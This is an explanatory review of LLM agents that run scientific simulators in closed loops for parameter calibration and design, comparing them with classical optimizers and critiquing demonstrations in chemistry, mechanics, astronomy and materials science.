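# LLM agents that run simulators and tools in closed loops for scientific tuning and design

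## What a closed-loop agent does and what it replaces

Many problems in science and engineering involve choosing the parameters of a simulator, a program that computes how a physical system behaves. A battery simulator, for example, computes a voltage curve from quantities such as the porosity of the electrodes and the speed at which lithium ions diffuse. Engineers can easily measure the voltage of a real battery, but often they cannot measure the porosity without destroying the cell. So they try some values, run the simulator, compare the simulated curve with the measured one, and try again. Search algorithms have done this work for decades. In the last few years, researchers have begun to give it to large language models (LLMs), the text-trained programs behind chatbots. They hope that a model trained on the battery literature can identify what is wrong with a bad fit.

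An agent here is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. It works in a closed loop when it uses each result to choose the next trial without a person in between.

### The loop and its parts

In each pass, the agent proposes parameters, the simulator runs with them, and a comparison step measures how far the output is from the target. The agent then uses that measurement to revise its proposal. This repeats until the fit is good enough, the budget runs out, or the model judges that it has finished, which it can do too early or too late.

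A language model on its own produces only text, so separate software, called the scaffold, writes the prompts, runs the tools, stores the records and enforces the limits. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's request to a tool, appends the tool's output to the conversation, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition.

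*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, ChemCrow. Under fixed labels, the model writes a Thought about where the task stands, an Action naming a tool, and an Action Input containing what the tool should receive. Text generation then pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result under the label Observation. The model then writes its next Thought. Replacing the chemistry tools with a simulator turns the same arrangement into a calibration agent. The record of reasoning, tool calls and results is the reasoning trace, which researchers read afterwards to learn how the agent arrived at its answer.

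### Three tasks that share the loop

A cup of coffee cooling from 90 °C in a 20 °C room can illustrate three kinds of problem. Estimating the cooling rate from recorded temperatures is a calibration problem, which engineers also call parameter estimation or an inverse problem. The goal is to find the simulator parameters whose output matches observed data. Choosing the wall thickness and lid fit that keep the coffee warm longest is a search for good settings, where the goal is to raise a score rather than match data. Tuning a machine-learning model is a search of this kind over hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a researcher fixes before training. Creating a new kind of cup is a design problem, in which the agent also decides what to vary, such as a vacuum layer, a narrower mouth or another material.

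Calibration, settings search and design differ in how their answers can be checked. For calibration, a tester can generate data from parameters they chose and see whether the agent recovers them. In a settings search, the true optimum is usually unknown, so the natural check is whether another method scores higher for the same effort. Design is harder to judge, and success at calibration is weak evidence about it, because the agent can move into regions where nobody has compared the simulator with reality. A high score there may reflect a flaw in the simulator.

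### Calibration under a budget

Write θ for the parameters, y(θ) for the simulated output, y_obs for the observed data, D for a distance between the two, and c(θ) for the cost of one simulation. Calibration with a total budget B is then the following problem:

choose trials θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ to make the smallest D(y(θᵢ), y_obs) as small as possible, subject to c(θ₁) + c(θ₂) + … + c(θₙ) ≤ B.

The limit applies to total computing time because runs can differ in length, with a finer grid or a longer simulated period taking more time. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance of this kind for batteries, summed over several charging and discharging protocols, and adds a term that penalizes undesirable parameter values.

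For the coffee, let the simulator be the formula T = 20 + 70·exp(−kt), with T in degrees Celsius, t in minutes and k the unknown cooling rate. A thermometer accurate to half a degree shows 50 °C after 10 minutes. A first guess of k = 0.05 gives 62.5 °C, so the simulated coffee cools too slowly. A second guess of k = 0.10 gives 45.8 °C, which is too cold. A straight line through the two results reaches 50 °C at about k = 0.087, where the simulator gives 49.2 °C. Interpolating again, between 0.05 and 0.087, gives k = 0.085 and a temperature of 49.9 °C. This is within the accuracy of the thermometer, so the loop can stop after four runs. Solving the formula exactly for 50 °C gives k = ln(70/30)/10, or about 0.0847. Any k between about 0.083 and 0.086 would also match the reading to within half a degree, so this measurement can't determine k more precisely.

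### When several answers fit equally well

In the simplest physical model, the cooling rate is k = hA/C, where h measures how readily heat passes from the cup to the air, A is the surface area and C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the cup and its contents by one degree. Suppose that A is 0.03 square metres and the agent has to find h and C separately. The data fit an h of about 47 watts per square metre per degree if C is 1,000 joules per degree, and an h of about 94 if C is 2,000. Both pairs give exactly the same cooling curve, so the agent could not tell them apart even with temperature readings taken every second for an hour.

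The parameters are not identifiable, meaning that the data do not single out one set of them. A different experiment can fix this. Weighing the coffee gives C almost directly. A small heater of known power would also work, because the temperature at which the cup settles gives hA, and the cooling rate then gives C. The same problem is severe in battery models. Chen and colleagues call it equifinality, and it is one reason they match the simulator to several protocols at once.

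When a parameter is poorly identifiable, very different values can fit the data about equally well. An agent can report h = 94, match the data to within a tenth of a degree, and still be wrong about h by a factor of two. The fit also does not support any physical explanation, however fluent, that the agent gives for why h should be 94. More searching will not help, whether by a language model or a classical algorithm.

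### What a black-box optimizer does with the same cup

Agents would mostly replace black-box optimizers, which are search algorithms that use only the settings already tried and their scores. Three of these optimizers are the usual baselines.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past trials and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next trial. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as best suited to problems with typically no more than 20 parameters, at most a few hundred trials, and simulations that take minutes or hours each. The method starts with a handful of trials spread over the allowed range, then fits a Gaussian process, a model that treats nearby settings as likely to have similar scores. The model gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty for every untried setting. The margin is zero at settings already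 tried (if the simulator has no noise) and widens with distance from them. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and margin to estimate how useful a trial at each point would be. The most common one, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a trial there would beat the best score so far. It favours points with good predicted scores and points about which little is known, a balance that *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on a variant of the method, calls the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

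From the first two coffee trials, this method receives only the distances from the target, 12.5 and 4.2 degrees, and not the temperatures, 62.5 and 45.8. It therefore cannot tell that one cup was too hot and the other too cold. A Gaussian process with ordinary settings might assume a typical error of 8 degrees, give or take 5, and a correlation between values of k that falls to about 0.37 when they are 0.05 apart, with k allowed to range from 0.01 to 0.15. At k = 0.085, almost exactly the right answer, this model predicts an error of 6.4 degrees, give or take 1.4. At k = 0.13 it predicts 4.2, give or take 3.4, so expected improvement selects about 0.13 for the third trial. The true error there is 10.9 degrees, so the search has moved in the wrong direction, but that result helps it choose a value near 0.09 for the fourth trial, where the error is about 2 degrees.

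CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of trials, called a population, from a bell-shaped distribution, say six values of k centred on 0.10. It runs them all, ranks them by error, and shifts and reshapes the bell towards the better ones before drawing the next batch. With one parameter the bell can only move, widen and narrow, but a second lets it tilt and stretch too. If h and C had to be found separately, the bell would tend to stretch along the line of pairs with the same ratio, and CMA-ES would return whichever point on that line happened to score best.

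TPE (the tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into a good group and the rest, and models where each group lies. It then samples where good trials are common relative to the rest. If the best trials so far had k between 0.08 and 0.10 and the others were scattered elsewhere, the next trial would probably fall in that range too.

Somebody has to choose the statistical model, and that choice carries assumptions about the problem, so the common description of all this as blind search is a little unfair. According to the survey *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the method's success depends on the true function belonging to the family that the model assumes. The smooth model above went wrong partly because it did not allow for the sharp dip in the coffee error at the right answer.

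Classical methods can also use more than the score. *Thinking inside the box* covers "grey-box" Bayesian optimization, in which the algorithm also uses partial knowledge of how the score is produced. In the coffee example, it would only need to model the temperature and then compute the error from it. One temperature above 50 °C and one below would then lead it to try a setting between the two, so it would avoid the detour to 0.13 without a language model.

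### What an agent may add

An agent can receive all of the simulator's output, as well as information the simulator doesn't produce. Chen and colleagues list full data trajectories, plots and diagnostic error messages as information that an LLM can interpret but a single score leaves out.

Whole curves matter because different errors in the simulator change the curve in different ways. If the recorded coffee temperature levels off at 23 °C while every simulated curve levels off at 20 °C, the simulator has the wrong room temperature, and no value of k can fix that. The error is visible in the tail of the curve, but an optimizer that adjusts only k would fit the early minutes a little worse to fit the late ones a little better, and return the resulting k as the optimum.

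An agent can also use error messages. When a simulation crashes, a black-box optimizer typically records a failure or a penalty score, while an agent can read why it crashed. ChemCrow, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, used similar feedback from a robotic synthesis platform. When the platform rejected a procedure with an error such as "not enough solvent", the agent raised the quantity and resubmitted the procedure until it passed. GPT-4, a 2023 model, could therefore repair a procedure from explicit error messages, but diagnosing a poor fit that produces no error message is harder.

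If the agent may also open the simulator's source code, it can read the formula in the coffee problem and solve for k without running the simulator. The coupled differential equations in a battery simulator cannot be solved this way, but the code may still show that two parameters enter only as a ratio, which means the data cannot separate them. Papers and handbooks supply typical values for a sensible first guess. The model already knows much of this from its training. Its prior knowledge is what it has from training or instructions before it sees any result of the current search.

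### The claim under test

The case for agents rests on the empirical claim that reasoning about causes finds good parameters in fewer runs than blind search. Chen and colleagues, for example, make this claim in a table that describes "Blind Search" as guided by a single loss and inefficient in its use of runs, and a "Hypothesis-Driven" agent as guided and efficient.

Evidence that an agent needs fewer runs than a classical method does not show that reasoning about causes is why. The agent may have received whole curves while the classical method received one number per run, in which case the fair comparison is with a grey-box method. The agent's first guess may have been close because the answer, or one like it, was in its training text. Or the classical method may have had poor settings. This can easily happen. In the coffee example, a different correlation length would have led to a different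 third trial.

In classical Bayesian optimization, a Gaussian process attaches an uncertainty estimate to every prediction, which a language model does not do by default. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (Ranković, Griffiths and Schwaller, 2026) argues that LLMs have rich scientific knowledge but are overconfident and lack the calibrated estimates that costly decisions need. It also argues that Bayesian optimization depends on domain expertise that rarely carries over from one problem to the next. Its method trains the language model through a Gaussian process, so that the two work as one optimizer. If such hybrids do well, it may be a mistake to treat agents and optimizers as competitors.

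### Where the idea comes from

Programs that test hypotheses against computed predictions are much older than language models. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragments an instrument records when it breaks molecules apart. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes three phases. The program first listed chemical groups the spectrum suggested or ruled out. It then generated every structure compatible with those lists. Finally, a part called the Predictor computed the spectrum each candidate would produce, discarded candidates that clashed with the measured spectrum, and ranked the rest by how well they matched it.

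DENDRAL's task was an inverse problem, and its Predictor was a simulator in the sense used here. Chemists supplied the rules, and the programmers were moving them into tables where a chemist could correct an entry and rerun the program. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) concede in *DENDRAL* that it is debatable whether the program was the first expert system, but they are sure it was the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning.

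Two features of DENDRAL have no ready equivalent in today's agents. First, anyone could inspect the rule behind each step. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that how an LLM reaches a conclusion is largely closed to scrutiny, and they doubt that its written reasoning follows scientific norms. Second, DENDRAL's structure generator was provably complete, so a chemist could see how many structures were consistent with the data. In a sample session that Lindsay and colleagues reproduce, 47 structures were still possible after a molecular formula and nine further constraints had been applied. An agent that returns a single best fit doesn't report how many other answers remain possible unless someone asks.

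Language models came into use for this work in 2023 with two chemistry agents, ChemCrow and Coscientist, both built on GPT-4. ChemCrow had 18 tools for tasks such as planning a synthesis or checking a compound's safety. Bran and colleagues remark that a chemist with the same tools could probably have obtained the same syntheses by hand, so the agent added automation. Coscientist appeared in April 2023 in the preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, and that December in *Nature* as *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023). It searched the web, read equipment manuals, wrote code and drove a liquid-handling robot. When it called a robot function by the wrong name, it looked up the documentation and corrected its own program.

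Boiko and colleagues also made an early comparison between a language model and an optimizer. They used two published datasets that record a reaction's yield under every combination of conditions. The model chose conditions for up to 20 rounds and received the recorded yield as feedback after each choice. In the first dataset, 20 rounds cover 5.2% of the possible combinations. They scored each trial as its yield minus the average yield, divided by the best possible yield minus the average, so random choice scores about zero and the best conditions score one. On the first dataset, GPT-4 scored higher than a standard Bayesian optimizer. Showing it ten random yields beforehand improved its first guesses but not the level it finally reached.

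The first guess comes before any results, so its score measures only prior knowledge. Boiko and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's training data included these datasets. They argued that its first guesses would have been better if it had, which is a reasonable inference but does not confirm that the datasets were absent. The result also comes from a 2023 model. Stronger models have since been used on chemistry problems. For example, Ríos-García and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their 2026 paper, though on tasks other than this game.

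*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, August 2025) is a survey that did much to popularize "agentic science" as the name for the whole field. It sorts AI systems into four levels of autonomy. At Level 1 the AI is a "computational oracle", a trained model that makes a prediction when a scientist asks for one. At Level 2 it is a research assistant that carries out a bounded sequence of actions toward a goal set by a person, then returns control to that person. At Level 3 it is an autonomous partner that forms, tests and revises its own hypotheses in an open-ended cycle. Level 4, an AI that invents new instruments and conceptual frameworks, is still a future prospect. Agentic science covers Levels 2 and 3.

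Most of the closed loops described above belong at Level 2. A person chooses the simulator, the parameters and the measure of fit, and the agent searches within those choices. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) observes that current scientific agents work mostly on computers, with simulations in place of the laboratory, so those choices usually also determine the world the agent experiments on. The levels are better read as a scale of ambition than as a measurement. Wei and colleagues cite Coscientist as an example of Level 3, but Boiko and colleagues call it "(semi-)autonomous" and report that people moved the plates between machines.

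## Demonstrations in mechanics and astronomy

When Chen and colleagues introduced their battery agent, they wrote that agents had already succeeded at inverse problems in solid mechanics (MechAgents, 2023) and at interpreting observations of galaxies (Mephisto, 2024). Each system's developers chose the problems and judged the answers themselves.

### A team of agents that writes simulation code

Engineers use the finite element method to compute how a solid part bends or stretches. They divide the part into small pieces called elements, approximate the displacement within each element with a simple function, and solve for the values that put the whole part in equilibrium. Someone has to specify the shape, the material, the conditions at the edges and the governing equation in a form the software can solve. *MechAgents* (Ni and Buehler, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could do this by writing scripts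 for FEniCS, an open-source finite-element package.

Their smaller team has two members. An assistant plans the work, writes the code and decides when the task is finished. A "user proxy" runs the code and sends back the output, including any error message. The first task was to simulate a square plate, one metre on each side, held at the left edge and stretched by 0.1 metres at the right. The assistant's first script crashed because it used two elastic constants without defining them. The assistant identified the missing constants from the error message, calculated them from the stiffness values in the task, and had a correct script after two rounds of debugging. In later rounds it changed the load from stretching to shearing, refined the mesh and cut a circular hole in the plate. In a separate conversation it replaced the linear material with a hyperelastic one, a type of model used for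 rubber.

The assistant did worse when a mistake produced no error message. When asked for the shear stress, it extracted the von Mises stress, which combines all the stress components into one number. The script ran, so the assistant declared the task complete. It corrected the mistake only after a person pointed it out.

Ni and Buehler then built a larger team of agents. A planner divides the task, a scientist formulates the mechanics, an engineer writes the code, an executor runs it, and a critic reviews the plan, the code and the results. A manager picks who speaks next and passes each message to everyone. All the roles that generate text use GPT-4 and differ only in their instructions. This team calculated the shear stress correctly on the first attempt.

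In a harder problem, the two teams had to find the total force on the right edge of a copper plate with a hole when the plate was stretched by 2%. The two-member team left out the hole, used the wrong equation and reported a force of zero, explaining that this was expected because the top and bottom edges were free to move. The larger team also got zero at first, but its critic said this seemed incorrect and correctly suggested that the code might not have identified the right edge properly. The corrected script gave about 2.05 billion newtons, which the critic called reasonable.

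The calculated force is reasonable if the plate is assumed to stay elastic. With the elastic constants the engineer used, a plate without a hole would need about 2.5 billion newtons per metre of thickness, and a hole lowers that figure. But the force is much too high for real copper, because it implies a stress of about 2,000 megapascals and copper starts to deform permanently at a few hundred at most. The task also gave no thickness, so the total force cannot be determined. The critic mentions neither problem in its final review, and Ni and Buehler, who checked the results by inspecting them, count the task as correctly completed.

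All of these are forward problems, in which the task supplies the parameters and the simulator computes the behaviour. MechAgents never searched for an unknown parameter, so it isn't evidence that agents have solved inverse problems in solid mechanics. It does show that GPT-4 could set up and debug a standard simulation in 2023, which a calibration agent may also need to do.

### What followed MechAgents

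Ni and Buehler attribute the larger team's success to its division of labour. But they describe only one conversation per team for the copper plate, and GPT-4 can give a different answer each time, so luck could also explain the difference. *Collaboration Dynamics And Reliability Challenges Of Multi-agent LLM Systems* (2024) tested the idea more thoroughly, with 1,120 trials of seven role combinations on four linear-elastic tasks, an average of 40 trials for each role combination on each task. Success depended more on whether the roles complemented each other than on team size.

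Later work reports success rates, but they measure different things. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which uses open-source models, reports 85.4% on the first try and 97.8% after self-correction. Its agents fill in parameters for a solver that people have already checked, so it does not compare its results with the roughly 60% of an earlier GPT-4 system that had to write a complete FEniCS script.

*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026), the most useful successor, tests whether a team of agents is still necessary. It runs general-purpose coding agents, with no simulation-specific roles, on benchmarks from papers about specialized systems. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 or Qwen3.5-Plus. All four models completed all 12 FEniCS tasks in MCP-SIM, while the original multi-agent system completed 11. On FEABench, a set of 15 harder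 problems for the commercial package COMSOL, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved 5, the same number as the specialized system, and the other two solved 3. On a fluid-dynamics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 of 110 cases whether or not it was told to criticize its own work before running the solver.

Shi and Zhang took the specialized systems' scores from the original papers, so part of the result may be due to newer models rather than the simpler design. Still, an engineer choosing a tool today has little reason to start by building a team of agents.

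MCP-SIM also counts a task as solved when the simulation converges, without comparing the solution with a reference. The von Mises mistake and the force of zero could both pass such a check. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap for finite-element code by examining whether models can write tests that separate correct code from incorrect code, and how consistent they are over repeated attempts. Solid mechanics still has a narrower range of benchmarks than fluid dynamics, according to *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026).

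### Finding the parameters of a bouncing ball

*SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023) gives language models a small inverse problem. The model has to choose a ball's release height and horizontal speed so that its third bounce lands within one metre of a point 50 metres away. In one version, only the model's first answer counts. In the other, a simulator runs the throw, and the model reads the result, criticizes its own reasoning and tries again, up to five times. The prompts can also include worked examples from earlier successes.

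The table gives the average miss in metres with two worked examples. Each figure comes from about 1,000 trials.

| Model | Ground | First answer only | With simulator feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | flat | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM-2 | wavy | 37.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | flat | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | wavy | 40.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-70b | flat | 21.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama-2-70b | wavy | 40.3 | 30.2 |

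The flat case has no air resistance, so the distance to the third bounce is proportional to the horizontal speed, and two runs of the simulator are enough. For example, if the first throw reaches 40 metres, raising the speed by a quarter gives 50. The models had up to five runs and still missed by 15 metres or more on average, so they made poor use of the feedback.

On wavy ground the ball can bounce backwards, and a small change at the start can move the landing point a long way. Errors were larger there, but feedback also helped more. Memery and colleagues then tested the models on a simulated pool table, where they had to pot one ball by setting a shot's five parameters. PaLM-2 did best, succeeding in 2.0% of trials with feedback, compared with 1.4% without it and 0.4% for random shots.

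Memery and colleagues' evidence from 2023 models is too weak to support their conclusion that language models have a fundamental shortcoming. Much stronger models now run simulators routinely, as Shi and Zhang's results show. The experiment is still better designed than many later demonstrations, with a success criterion that needs no judgement, about a thousand trials per condition, and a comparison without the simulator.

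### Fitting the light of a galaxy

A full spectrum of a distant galaxy takes a lot of telescope time, so astronomers often measure its brightness through a series of filters instead. This gives them 20 to 40 numbers, from which they try to work out the galaxy's stars, dust and gas. CIGALE, a widely used program, does the forward calculation. It takes assumptions about when the stars formed, how much dust lies in front of them, and whether the galaxy has an active galactic nucleus (AGN), a bright centre powered by matter falling into a black hole. From these it predicts the brightness in each filter, or band. The usual measure of fit is

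χ² = the sum over all bands of ((observed − predicted) / measurement uncertainty)²,

so a lower value means a closer match. Dust makes a galaxy look redder, and so does an older population of stars. Very different galaxies can therefore fit the same data, which is the identifiability problem of the coffee cup again.

*Interpreting Multi-band Galaxy Observations with Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents Mephisto, an agent built on GPT-4o that revises a model's physical assumptions as well as its numbers. At each step the agent receives the observations, the current CIGALE model and the fit result, with every band labelled good, overestimated or underestimated. Sun and colleagues used these labels because language models were unreliable with raw numbers and could not read scientific plots well. The agent proposes four revisions, each changing a component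 or its range of values, and CIGALE fits all four. The search forms a tree, in which the agent sometimes follows the newest branch deeper and sometimes returns to unexplored alternatives.

Mephisto keeps two kinds of memory. A temporary memory records what the agent has tried on the current galaxy and how the fit changed. A knowledge base stores lessons, written in ordinary sentences, for use on later galaxies. For example, if the model underestimates the mid-infrared light, more dust and a larger AGN contribution can improve the fit. A lesson stays in the knowledge base only if trial runs show that it helps.

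Sun and colleagues first tried the agent on 32 varied galaxies observed by the James Webb Space Telescope, and the fits improved as the knowledge base grew. They then gave it 31 Little Red Dots, compact red objects whose nature astronomers still dispute, including whether they contain an AGN. For a typical one, the agent found two explanations that fit: a dusty galaxy forming many stars, without an AGN, or a nearly dust-free galaxy with one. Sun and colleagues found the agent's estimates of stellar mass and dust consistent with a human team's published values, and described Mephisto's proficiency as near-human.

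This is less impressive than it sounds, because CIGALE already contains an optional AGN component, so the agent could reach both explanations by fitting the data with and without it. The comparison with human answers also seems to have been loose. *Mephisto* (Sun, Ting and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, discusses the same example galaxy, but there the solutions with an AGN have more dust than those without. Yet both versions report good agreement with the same published values.

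The published values also don't establish what the objects are. AAS Nova's *All Alone With No AGN to Call Home?* (2025) describes a study in which human astronomers fitted models with and without an AGN to 124 Little Red Dots, penalizing the AGN version for its extra parameters. The model without an AGN scored better for about 70% of the objects. Mephisto can't test a third idea, a black hole embedded in dense gas, because CIGALE has no component for it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the system a copilot rather than an autonomous scientist.

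### Mephisto against a grid search

The 2025 version adds a much larger test, again with GPT-4o as the main model, on 256 galaxies chosen to evenly cover a wide range of masses, distances, dust levels and star formation rates. For comparison, Sun and colleagues ran CIGALE on a fixed grid of 360 million parameter combinations. Mephisto evaluated 1 to 6 million combinations per galaxy, roughly 1% of the grid. They report that its χ² stayed within 20% of the grid's best value and was below that value for some galaxies.

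Most of the language models tested, including GPT-4o, failed to find any solution within the 20% limit for 10 to 20% of the galaxies. Individual proposals failed more often. On 48 galaxies that the agent had not learned from, 68% of its proposals missed the limit without the knowledge base and 57% with it. The knowledge base therefore helps, but the system works largely because it makes many proposals and keeps the best.

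A full grid is also a weak baseline. With ten parameters, 360 million points allow only about seven values per parameter, and most of those points describe galaxies that look nothing like the target. Almost any search that uses the results of earlier trials should need far fewer points. Sun and colleagues mention established programs that sample the parameters adaptively, but they did not compare Mephisto with any of them. In most cases where Mephisto beat the grid, it had changed components that the grid held fixed, so the two were searching different spaces.

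The test does support the narrower claim that an agent can choose among physical models, not just tune one. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), astronomers have since used Mephisto on Zangetsu, a faint, diffuse galaxy so unusual that conventional fitting was unreliable. Mephisto costs about two dollars per galaxy with GPT-4o, so analysing the billions of galaxies in coming surveys would cost as much as building a space telescope, although cheaper models did nearly as well.

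### Agents as inspectors of fits

More recent astronomy agents leave the numerical search to ordinary fitting software and use the language model to inspect the results. In *Egent*, Ting and Saad (2025) apply this approach to absorption lines in stellar spectra. They checked their agent against human measurements of 18,615 lines and describe the model's main role as quality control.

*Toward Automated Strong-Lens Modeling with Agentic Workflows* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest example so far, Lens-Orchestra, which is built on two GPT-5.6 models. It works on gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or several images. Astronomers adjust a model of the lens's mass until it reproduces those images. Software does the fitting, but a person usually has to mask unrelated objects, supply a first guess and spot fits that make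 no physical sense.

Lens-Orchestra gives these decisions to agents, which, unlike Mephisto, can look at the images directly. Three agents independently inspect each image and vote on what to mask. They also estimate the Einstein radius, roughly the radius of the ring that the arcs trace. The fitting program uses this estimate as a starting point but may still search a wider range in case it is wrong. After each of six stages, another agent examines the result and accepts it, changes a permitted setting and retries, or stops and asks for a person. The agents can't alter the code or the physics.

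Cao and colleagues ran the system without human intervention on 185 lens candidates from the Euclid space telescope. It completed 149 fits and stopped on the other 36. Human inspectors judged 140 of the completed fits usable and 9 unacceptable, and they agreed that all 36 stopped fits had failed. For the usable fits, the Einstein radii differed from previously released values by a median of 0.12%, with a typical scatter of 2.73%.

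Of the 45 lenses without a usable model, 25 failed because of bad masking in crowded images and 13 because one of the lensed images was too faint. The agents themselves caught 36 of the 45 failures. This is progress over MechAgents, whose assistant accepted a force of zero, though the tasks differ and the lens agents had written criteria for recognizing common failures.

### What a builder's demonstration can establish

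One success shows that a task is feasible, but it is weak evidence of how often the system works. An agent that solves a problem on its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5%, which would still produce that result one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%, so the difference between 11 and 12 on MCP-SIM is not meaningful. Of Cao and colleagues' 185 models, 140 were usable, which puts the rate between about 69% and 82% for lenses of the same kind.

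Researchers can only tell whether a simpler method would be enough by running the same cases again without the agent, however often the agent succeeds. Cao and colleagues compare the agents' starting guess with the software's default for a single lens, but they do not report how many of the 185 the fitting software would have modelled on default settings. The agents' contribution to the 140 is therefore unknown.

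The success rate could well be lower on lenses from new surveys. All 185 candidates were high-confidence lenses for which astronomers had already released a mass model, including the 36 on which the agents gave up. Cao and colleagues expect new surveys to find on the order of 100,000 lenses. Many of those could be fainter or more crowded, and faint images and crowded fields caused most of the failures.

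## Design demonstrations in materials and energy systems

A new design can only be judged against a baseline, such as an existing product or the best result of another search method. It has no observation to match, whereas astronomers can compare a lens model with an image of the real lens. Until somebody builds the design, the simulator's score is the only evidence of whether it is better or worse than the baseline.

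A design's score is its real performance plus the simulator's error, so picking the highest score favours designs that the simulator overrates as well as designs that really perform well. If all the designs were equally good and the simulator's errors were random, with a standard deviation of 5%, the best-scoring of 50 designs would look about 11% better than average, and the best of 1,000 about 16% better. A more thorough search can therefore raise the score without improving the design.

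Systematic errors are worse, because a search can move towards designs that these errors make look better than they are. If a simulator of coffee cups leaves out evaporation, a lid seems to retain very little heat, and a search that also minimizes cost will remove it.

### Agents that run materials tools

Some work presented as materials discovery automates the calculations a designer needs but not the design itself. *CheMatAgent* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model 137 tools, ranging from simple look-ups to reaction predictions. Of these, 82 come from pymatgen, a Python library for analysing materials, and eight from ChemCrow. *CheMatAgent* divides the work between two models, one that picks the next tool and one that writes the tool's inputs and corrects them after an error.

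The system builds a tree in which each branch is a different sequence of tool calls, and a third model scores every new step. To decide which branch to extend, the search calculates

V + C·√(ln N / (1 + n))

for each one. V is the branch's current value, n is how often the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to the point where it splits off, and C sets the weight on exploration. The search therefore favours branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried, much as an acquisition function does in Bayesian optimization. When a branch reaches a final answer, a fourth model grades it, and the search updates V for every step that led there.

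Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 chemistry questions that each need several tools, with GPT-4o judging whether the answers agreed with a reference. Tree search raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 58% to 62% and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 57%. With 200 questions, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 15% to 55% after training on similar questions and reached 72% with both training and tree search. For this model, training seems to have mattered more than search.

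CheMatAgent was tested only on questions with reference answers, so the tests didn't involve designing or making a material. The review *Agentic material science* (2026) describes a comparison in which tools helped with specialized tasks such as synthesis prediction but could lower scores on general chemistry questions.

Researchers have since tested stronger models on harder work. *AutoDFT* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 94.1% of 34 tasks in density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to compute a material's properties from quantum mechanics. These tasks involve running simulations and repairing the ones that fail, so the pass rate is not comparable with those from earlier tests.

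*Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of 11 agents for molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of individual atoms. Argonne National Laboratory publicized the system in an August 2026 press release, *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials*. A user asks for a property in plain language. One agent builds the crystal structure, and another finds an interatomic potential, the formula for the forces between atoms, searching the web if necessary. Others write the input file for the LAMMPS simulator, correct it after a crash, run the job on a computing cluster and analyse the output. For melting points, OpenAI's o3 judges from images of the atoms whether about half of the sample has melted.

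Vriza and colleagues tested the team of agents on six known materials: gold, iron, titanium, silicon and two alloys. The agents' values for lattice spacing and cohesive energy matched a human expert's to every reported digit for all but a gold–copper alloy, where they differed by 0.2% and 0.018%. The expert used the same starting structures and potentials as the agents, and LAMMPS gives the same output for the same input. The match therefore shows that the agents set up the runs correctly, but it is little evidence of how close the values are to those of real materials. That depends mostly on the potential, and Vriza and colleagues think that choosing one still needs human judgement.

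One of the agents' own checks was also weak. They computed gold's elastic constants at two deformation sizes, one ten times the other, and accepted the result because the two sets of numbers matched exactly. An exact match could also mean the second setting never took effect.

Vriza and colleagues at Argonne did not design or make a material, and they leave a closed design loop to future work. *ChatAtom* (2026), a later system that also used an Argonne cluster, goes further by generating its own hypotheses and testing them in a series of simulations.

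### A search for molecules that bind to a crystal

In *PerovAgent* (Cha, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol directs a search for ligands, molecules that coat a tiny crystal and protect its surface. The crystal is caesium lead bromide, one of a family of materials for solar cells and light-emitting diodes. Ligands that come off easily leave defects, so the agent looks for molecules that bind strongly.

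In each experiment the agent proposes molecules as strings of text. When it modifies an earlier molecule, it also predicts whether the new one will bind more strongly, and why. Ordinary software then places the molecule at a gap in the crystal surface, lets the atoms settle and computes

E_bind = E_full − (E_vacancy + E_ligand),

which is the energy of the coated surface minus the energies of the uncoated surface and the free molecule. A more negative value means stronger binding. The energies come from MatterSim, a neural network that imitates DFT at a fraction of the cost. The agent reads the result and decides whether to try something new, modify a promising molecule, test a general rule or stop.

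Over ten campaigns the agent evaluated 1,426 different molecules. The best binding energy, averaged across campaigns, improved from −3.59 electronvolts after the first round to −4.64 near the end. Each winning molecule took two to ten successive modifications, so the improvement did not come from a lucky first guess. Cha and colleagues compare the agent with its starting points and not with another search method, so a simple genetic algorithm with the same number of evaluations might have done as well.

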